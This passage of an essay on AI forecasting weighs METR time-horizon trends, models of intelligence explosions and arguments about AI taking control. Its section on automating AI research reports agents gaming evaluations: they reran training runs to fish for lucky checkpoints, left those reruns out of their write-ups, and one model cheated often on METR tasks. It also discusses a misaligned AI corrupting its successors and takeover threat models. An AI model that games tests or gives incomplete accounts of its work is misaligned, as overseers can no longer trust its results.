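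An error in the measured time horizons shifts the date of every threshold equally, while an error in the doubling time shifts distant thresholds more than near ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for mistakes in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error would shift the work-month threshold by seven weeks and the work-year threshold by three months. But if the completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift every date by about five months.

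The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models scored lower on the new set and some recent ones scored higher. At the old rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a work-year in mid-2029 rather than autumn 2028. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it now measures a slightly different trend.

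### What would count as overtaking?

An agent that fails at half its year-long projects has hardly overtaken people. Under METR's formula, requiring a higher success rate always shortens the horizon, but how much depends on a, the steepness of the curve. If a is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents reach 80% success on year-long projects two doublings after they reach 50%, or about nine months later at 131 days per doubling. If a is ½, the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, and the delay is 17 months. For 99% success, the delay is 2.4 years if a is 1 and 4.8 years if a is ½.

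Dates for reliable AI therefore depend heavily on a detail that barely affects the 50% trend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites a preprint in which Pranay Mahendrakar compared three models of how agents fail and reached the same conclusion. Better data would help, but METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the one at 50%.

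OpenAI's *Research acceleration* casts some doubt on that expectation. It estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the tasks are treated as three and six hours long, fitting METR's formula to these four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The fit is rough because it extends a curve from long tasks down to short ones, but the result is consistent with Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon, which are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google.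 On this evidence, AI is completing long research tasks much more often, but the length of task it can complete reliably has grown only slightly.

How much reliability matters depends on the job. If a computer can check a proof, one correct proof in a hundred attempts may be enough. Steering a large ship requires far greater reliability.

Task length is a questionable threshold too. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most large software projects are a bit like this. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, but a team can divide up a month's work and nearly always divides up a year's. Cotra suggests that many big projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that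 can consistently do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. At 131 days per doubling, the 50% horizon would pass 80 hours in early 2027. Cotra doubts that dividing projects among agents would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

Even an AI that could reliably complete a year's worth of software work would not have overtaken people in the sense the argument needs. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent could build in a week what takes a programmer a year and still be a poor judge of which project is worth building. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study revealed little about AI able to replace most workers, except that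 the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. It objected to people who took the study as confirmation that such AI was five years away.

Still, AI doesn't have to overtake people at everything to matter. If it could do all the work of AI research, its weakness at discussing films would make little difference to what happened next. So anyone who predicts when AI will overtake people should say which abilities they mean and why those abilities matter.

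### Exponential curves and S-curves

All the dates in the table assume that the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. Many things that grow exponentially at first later follow an S-curve: growth slows as they approach a ceiling, and then they level off. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the growth rate

r × (1 − x/L)

where x is the present level, L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than on a pure exponential. At half the ceiling, it is half as fast.

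Suppose AI agents could never get past a horizon of 120 hours on METR's tasks. By the time they reached 12 hours, a tenth of that limit, their doubling time would have lengthened from 131 days to about 146. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so METR could easily have missed the slowdown. Yet these agents would never reach a horizon of one work-month. The same data fit a ceiling of 120,000 hours just as well.

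METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. With data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings. METR also reports no sign of growth slowing, but that only rules out ceilings close to the present level.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted two S-curves to METR's data, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning. The base-model curve was steepest just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The paper predicted that the reasoning curve would soon pass its steepest point too, and that capabilities would level off in the near future. Its model fits the data better than METR's exponential, but it also has more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit easier to get. Three months after the paper appeared in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview passed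 the 16-hour limit of METR's reliable range, and in November, Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The paper's use of two curves is a good idea even if the plateau doesn't come on time. Several S-curves in a row can look like one long exponential, as each new technique takes over from one whose gains are slowing. Growth then continues only if developers find the next technique in time, and nobody can tell from the existing data points whether they will.

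In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated an even steeper curve. They noticed that the percentage growth rate of world population had itself been rising. Their formula for the population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026. With 67 years left in 1960, it gave 2.7 billion, close to the true figure of 3 billion, but it gave an infinite population on the final date.

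That day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The formula had fitted centuries of data, but the percentage growth rate peaked within a decade of the forecast and then fell as families had fewer children. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the case to criticize the idea of an intelligence explosion. He notes that the United Nations expected population to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that people who predict an explosion must argue that growth will stay fast over many orders of magnitude, not just that it is fast now.

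He is right about where the burden lies. Von Foerster's curve also predicted an infinite population, which is impossible. A horizon of 2,000 hours is not impossible in that way, so the comparison is a reason to ask what drives AI's growth, but not to think that growth is about to stop.

*METR Time Horizons* expected the recent fast progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning from a small base, and they could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so fast once it took up a sizeable share of their computing. It also argued that companies cannot keep buying chips at this pace in the longer run, because continuing after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Another reason to expect slower growth is that the best models have already passed the easy stretch Fithian found in METR's tasks. So far, though, the 2026 results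 show no slowdown, and AI systems that help with AI research could push the growth rate up.

A ceiling on AI capability would prevent AI from overtaking people only if it were below human ability. Chess ability probably has a ceiling, but engines passed every person well before reaching it.

### The forecasting record

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for sixty years, and the early predictions set the date too early. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and the later of those dates has not yet passed.

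Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) collected later forecasts in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated technology trends to predict AGI in about 2029. Researchers gave later dates. A survey at a 2009 AGI conference had a median of 2045 for superhuman AGI, and groups surveyed a few years later had medians between 2040 and 2050. Researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015 gave a median of 2061 for AI that does every task better than human workers. In that survey, respondents from Asia expected it more than 30 years sooner than respondents from North America. They all had much the same research to go on, so it is hard to treat the median as a measurement.

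Recent forecasts are narrower, and some can now be checked against results. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (July 2025) reported METR's finding that AI's time horizon was doubling every seven months, which suggested that AI might take on months-long projects by the early 2030s. At that rate, the 60-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would have grown to about two and a half hours by November. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was more than five hours, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval was above the trend.

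Yet progress in 2025 was slower than some people had thought possible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that it had not. He wrote that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but that very large training runs had not produced any very large jumps.

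Forecasting errors in 2026 have mostly been underestimates. On January 14, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But in its November study, METR attributed most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI.

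Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow can depend on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that agents would complete months-long software tasks by about now. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks agents can complete by a factor of more than 100. But thezvi thinks the research speedup METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. The forecasters seem to have expected AI to become reliable at long tasks before it could speed up research this much.

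### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, expects AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Hardly anyone could pass that test, so Legg and Hassabis could agree on how fast AI is improving and still give different dates.

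Other forecasts concern AI's effect on its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now thinks the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and worries that others treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

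Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Because he is forecasting harm, his prediction depends on the later steps of the argument as well as on capability. Mother Jones describes this timing as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

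Many of these forecasters revised their dates after METR's study of Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published version, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how much the study should have changed anyone's forecast. The forecasters also read each other and rely on the same few charts, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had separate evidence.

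This uncertainty is no reason to think the danger is distant. The wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is consistent with AI reaching a horizon of one work-year in November 2027 as well as in March 2029. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, and in 2026 they mostly underestimated it. Anyone who dismisses a 2028 date because the trend might change also needs a reason to think growth will slow, and soon enough to delay that date.

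People don't need a date to prepare. Everitt and colleagues compare AGI to earthquakes, which cities build for even when the chance of one is fairly low. In thezvi's view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year. How early to start depends on how long the preparation takes. If a safeguard takes four years to build, people have to begin once there is a serious chance of needing it within four years, even though they will probably still disagree about the date.

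## Will growth speed up when AI does AI research?

Anyone who extends METR's trend into the future assumes that the doubling time will stay the same. People did nearly all the AI research behind the early part of that trend, but AI systems are now doing a growing share of the research. I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines did all of it, with each machine designing a better one.

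This loop does not have to end in an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the one before. The loop never stops, but no machine is ever 22% better than the first. If every machine instead improves on its designer by 10%, the hundredth successor is nearly 14,000 times as good as the first machine.

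Chalmers tried to rule out the shrinking series with his proportionality thesis, the claim that a designer's skill at building intelligent systems always rises in proportion to the designer's own intelligence. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer is also 10% better at design, and the gains don't shrink. As evidence, he argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance.

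Thorstad objects that Chalmers relies on a single moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design in his example. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.

### The growth equation

Researchers who model the loop usually start from one equation:

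dA/dt = kA^r

A is AI capability, k sets the initial speed of growth, and r sets how strongly current capability feeds back into growth. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote, or a singularity.

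Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.69 a year, so that capability doubles in a year when r is 1. At time 5/k, about 7.2 years, A has reached 32 if r is 0.8 and about 148 if r is 1. If r is 1.2, A has passed every finite level. But at time 1/k, about 17 months, the three values are 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1. With measurements as noisy as METR's, an observer could not tell then which of the three curves AI was on.

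Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows where r comes from. He starts with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's results and having to coordinate when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce by about 19%.

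With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows down. AI changes this because better software supplies more researchers. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, where C is computing power and A is how efficiently the software turns computing power into research work. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

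dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore explodes if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the ideas. If λ is 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 when β is 0.3 and 0.8 when β is 0.7.

### How large is r?

Nobody has measured r well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates rely on training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The number of AI researchers a company can run also depends on how much computing power a finished model needs to run, and nobody knows whether the same research effort would reduce that as much.

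The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they use little. An estimate that attributes the whole gain to ideas will therefore exaggerate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Economists have also tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in a growth explosion.

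The derivation of r leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In one version of its model, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest models, labour can hardly replace computing power. An AI company would then gain almost nothing from a million extra AI researchers without more chips. But the paper's estimate depends heavily on how the model describes research. Researchers might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments, reducing the computing power experiments need, or working on ideas that don't need experiments.

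### The time around the loop

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a quirk of raising A to a power. If dA/dt = A log A, a system that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually outruns every exponential, but it is finite on every date. To find out whether a growth law f(A) has an asymptote, he adds up the time needed for each small gain:

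t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of kA^1.2, it becomes infinite after 5/k years, which is the 7.2 years in the example. If it grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it never becomes infinite in finite time. Even Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, thought the second kind of growth more plausible, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

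Ord's more important result is that a minimum delay between AI models keeps capability finite at any given date. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a minimum, whether six months or six seconds, only a finite number of cycles can happen by any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so the total is also finite.

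An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per generation would produce an asymptote. But if they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. In 1985 Solomonoff described a case where the time shrinks fast enough. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after four years.

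In practice, each cycle of AI improvement takes some minimum time. Ord estimates that finding a successor to today's best chip-printing technology takes decades and improving the main stage of training takes months, while rewriting the software around a model can take seconds but accounts for little of the total improvement. He finds it plausible that the growth rate will climb as machines take over the work, followed by steady exponential growth at machine speed and then a plateau.

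Growth could still be extremely fast. If capability doubled on every trip around the research loop and the shortest possible trip took a month, capability could grow 4,096-fold in a year without an asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so ruling one out changes less than it seems to. It does weaken the common inference that accelerating growth signals a coming singularity. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% can continue in the same pattern forever without producing one. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude an explosion.

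The usual model also leaves out gains in intelligence. In the derivation of r, A stands for efficiency, so a higher A means more copies of the same researcher rather than a cleverer one. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He sees it as a lower limit in one respect, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make current methods good at everything, especially in fields where no program can score an answer.

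*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this worry. In its model, only people can do some research tasks, and the share of those tasks shrinks as AI improves. In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates: the growth of effective computing power, and the rate at which the remaining human tasks stop holding the work back. An explosion happens only if the slower rate, adjusted for crowding, outweighs β. For instance, if AI never learned to choose good research questions, adding a billion more copies would not cause an explosion.

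### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad gives five reasons to think that no intelligence explosion will take AI far beyond people. The first is that the burden of proof falls on those who predict one. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts something like this needs many excellent reasons, and that evidence merely consistent with it isn't enough. Progress since 2024 doesn't meet that standard. It has been faster than before, but it has held steady at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while growth in Bostrom's model keeps accelerating.

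He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put in more money and people as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.

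The faster progress since 2024 doesn't refute this, because companies have also been spending far more on AI. But the figure for Moore's law supports Thorstad less than it appears to. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count about three million times. If effort had to rise 18-fold to keep that up, β is about a fifth of λ. Had the supply of researchers grown as fast as the transistor count, r in the growth equation would have been well above 1. An explosion can still happen when ideas get harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that many of his opponents' models already include diminishing returns. Drug research is a much worse precedent for an explosion, and nobody knows whether AI research is more like drug research or chip research.

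His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. METR's figures for Anthropic, a 12-fold speedup for individual staff and a 1.9-fold speedup for the company's progress, fit this well. AI would produce them if it sped up about half of the work 12-fold and left the other half unchanged, though this is only an illustration, because the 12-fold figure is weak. The bottlenecks are real, but progress nearly doubled in speed despite them, and it will speed up further if AI takes over some of the work it has not yet sped up.

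The fourth constraint is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits risk overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. AI companies have kept making progress since 2024 by buying far more chips, which they cannot do at this pace indefinitely. However, a software-driven explosion would not need better chips to start, since the growth equation holds computing power constant. Physical limits would affect where that growth stopped.

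Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

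Ord weakens this argument considerably. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. The same history of chess programs can therefore be described as linear growth in rating or exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The time horizon and the ECI have the same ambiguity. Thorstad's challenge still stands in another form, because anyone who predicts a millionfold rise in intelligence should explain what that would mean. The ambiguity matters less for the question of an asymptote, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too.

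### Ten times or a million times

All five doubts are about growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but denies that it will go on to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. The claim that AI will clearly surpass people requires much less growth, and under the growth equation it depends little on r. These are the times needed for three sizes of gain if capability initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

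| Gain in capability | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 22 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 107 years | 20 years | 6.8 years |

The value of r changes the time needed for a millionfold gain by a century, but for a tenfold gain by only 18 months. Nobody can say how many multiples of today's capability AI would need to surpass people at most intellectual work, since the scale is arbitrary. But AI has already contributed to work on mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so the gain needed is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. If so, step 2 of the argument, that AI will come to far exceed people, could be true in the sense that matters most even if Thorstad is right about the explosion.

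### Can AI do the research?

The derivation of r assumed that AI does all the research. Two 2026 studies tested whether current agents can carry out whole projects, and in both the agents fell well short.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a model after the main stage of its training. The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) for comparison, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

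On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch put the figure at 15%. That gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. A person would have to check all work of this kind, which cancels part of the labor saved.

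Newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still could not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. This suggests that these agents have trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables has changed in character. The agent had six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

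The agents did all of the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled those of the original authors. They did worse when an idea failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. In about 15 rounds of self-review, the reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

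These studies cover only one invention and two papers. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and the core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may explain part of its poor result in Epoch's test. Both companies have since released stronger models. Even so, METR reached a similar verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol with a different method. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR judged the model unable to fully automate AI research. METR could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon because it cheated so often. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

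### The speed-up inside laboratories

AI can speed up research without being able to run a project alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code rather than its value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled a person's output, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

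Some of Anthropic's tests don't rely on anyone's opinion. In one, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

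By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

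The laboratories' numbers and the failed research projects are compatible, because agents are very good at research when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can score the result, and much weaker when they have to decide what is worth trying or when to give up. How far this weakness holds AI back depends on how much AI research requires such decisions. Anthropic argues that little of it does, because breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier work needs the open-ended skills they tested.

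Suppose AI did 95% of research work instantly, and people still did the other 5%, the choosing and judging. If people worked no faster than before, research would run 20 times as fast. That would be a large one-off speed-up, and it would become an explosion only if AI kept taking over more of the remaining human work.

Early signs suggest that growth might speed up. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked models what they would do instead. A judging model rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving. It doesn't show that their judgement is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. According to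 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Danger without an explosion

None of the dangers people associate with self-improving AI strictly needs an asymptote, or even a growth rate that keeps rising. Ord considers a plain tenfold speed-up, which changes nothing about the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A rival company six months behind the leader would find itself five years behind in the old terms, which makes it likelier that one company, or one system, ends up ahead of everybody. The jump from one model to the next could also be large enough that people never get to learn from the mistakes of a moderately dangerous one. And a misaligned AI that did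 the research could deliberately corrupt every model after it. (Safety research may also fall behind, which is a matter of speed in its own right.)

Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophe are harder to make without an intelligence explosion. If powerful AI arrives slowly, competitors and governments have time to respond, so a single system is unlikely to take control of everything. A less capable system may also lack the means to destroy humanity, since even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. And if the threat is far off, today's safety work may be of little use against it, and later generations will be better placed to deal with it.

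His point about distance is much less convincing now that people who run AI laboratories expect human-level systems within about three years. His other two points are still good objections to a sudden takeover by a single machine. They are weaker objections to Ord's tenfold speed-up, which would give governments about five weeks to respond to what would previously have been a year of progress.

Many people who build these systems are already worried, though the value of r is unsettled. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 1*, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 warning that automated AI research is close and that companies are racing towards it faster than they can handle. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of this research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

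## Does greater intelligence give power over people?

Step 3 of the argument is that greater intelligence gives control over outcomes. The usual evidence is Bostrom's example of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people. Stuart Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the gorilla problem, which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

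AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out an argument that humans will lose control of the future because AI will replace them as the "species" with the greatest cognitive abilities. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future.) The argument's evidence is that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it because of their superior cognitive abilities.

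The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces this argument to the premise that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, one more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He likes the intuition but calls the argument "very far from airtight logic". His premise also assumes that AI would be more powerful than humans, which step 3 has to establish.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more careful version of the argument in 2020. He expected AI systems to become more capable than people at the kinds of tasks people use to maintain and exert control. If the systems then didn't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful species. Ngo's wording avoids the objection that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. But it also makes the argument harder to prove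 from the evidence so far, because nobody has good measurements of how fast AI is improving at the tasks he describes.

Bostrom suggested in 2015 that intelligence might produce control because intelligent beings can anticipate threats and plan around them. He used this to explain why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch, though they had reasons to, and said that a superintelligent machine would anticipate and plan much better than people do.

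### A genius in the Stone Age

The first objection is that humans don't owe their dominance to individual intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may need all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing on its own. Bob benefits from discoveries that millions of people made and passed on, and from the banks, companies and communications that let strangers work together.

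If Grace is right, a machine slightly cleverer than any person could do little more than a person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his time, working on it. Anyone who expects one somewhat superhuman AI to design even better weapons by itself is confusing what a person can do with what a society can do.

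Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but none can solve a 10, the whole profession can't solve a 10, and the first machine to solve one has surpassed all of them together. The Riemann hypothesis looks like a problem of this kind, although a mathematician guided Claude's approach to it.

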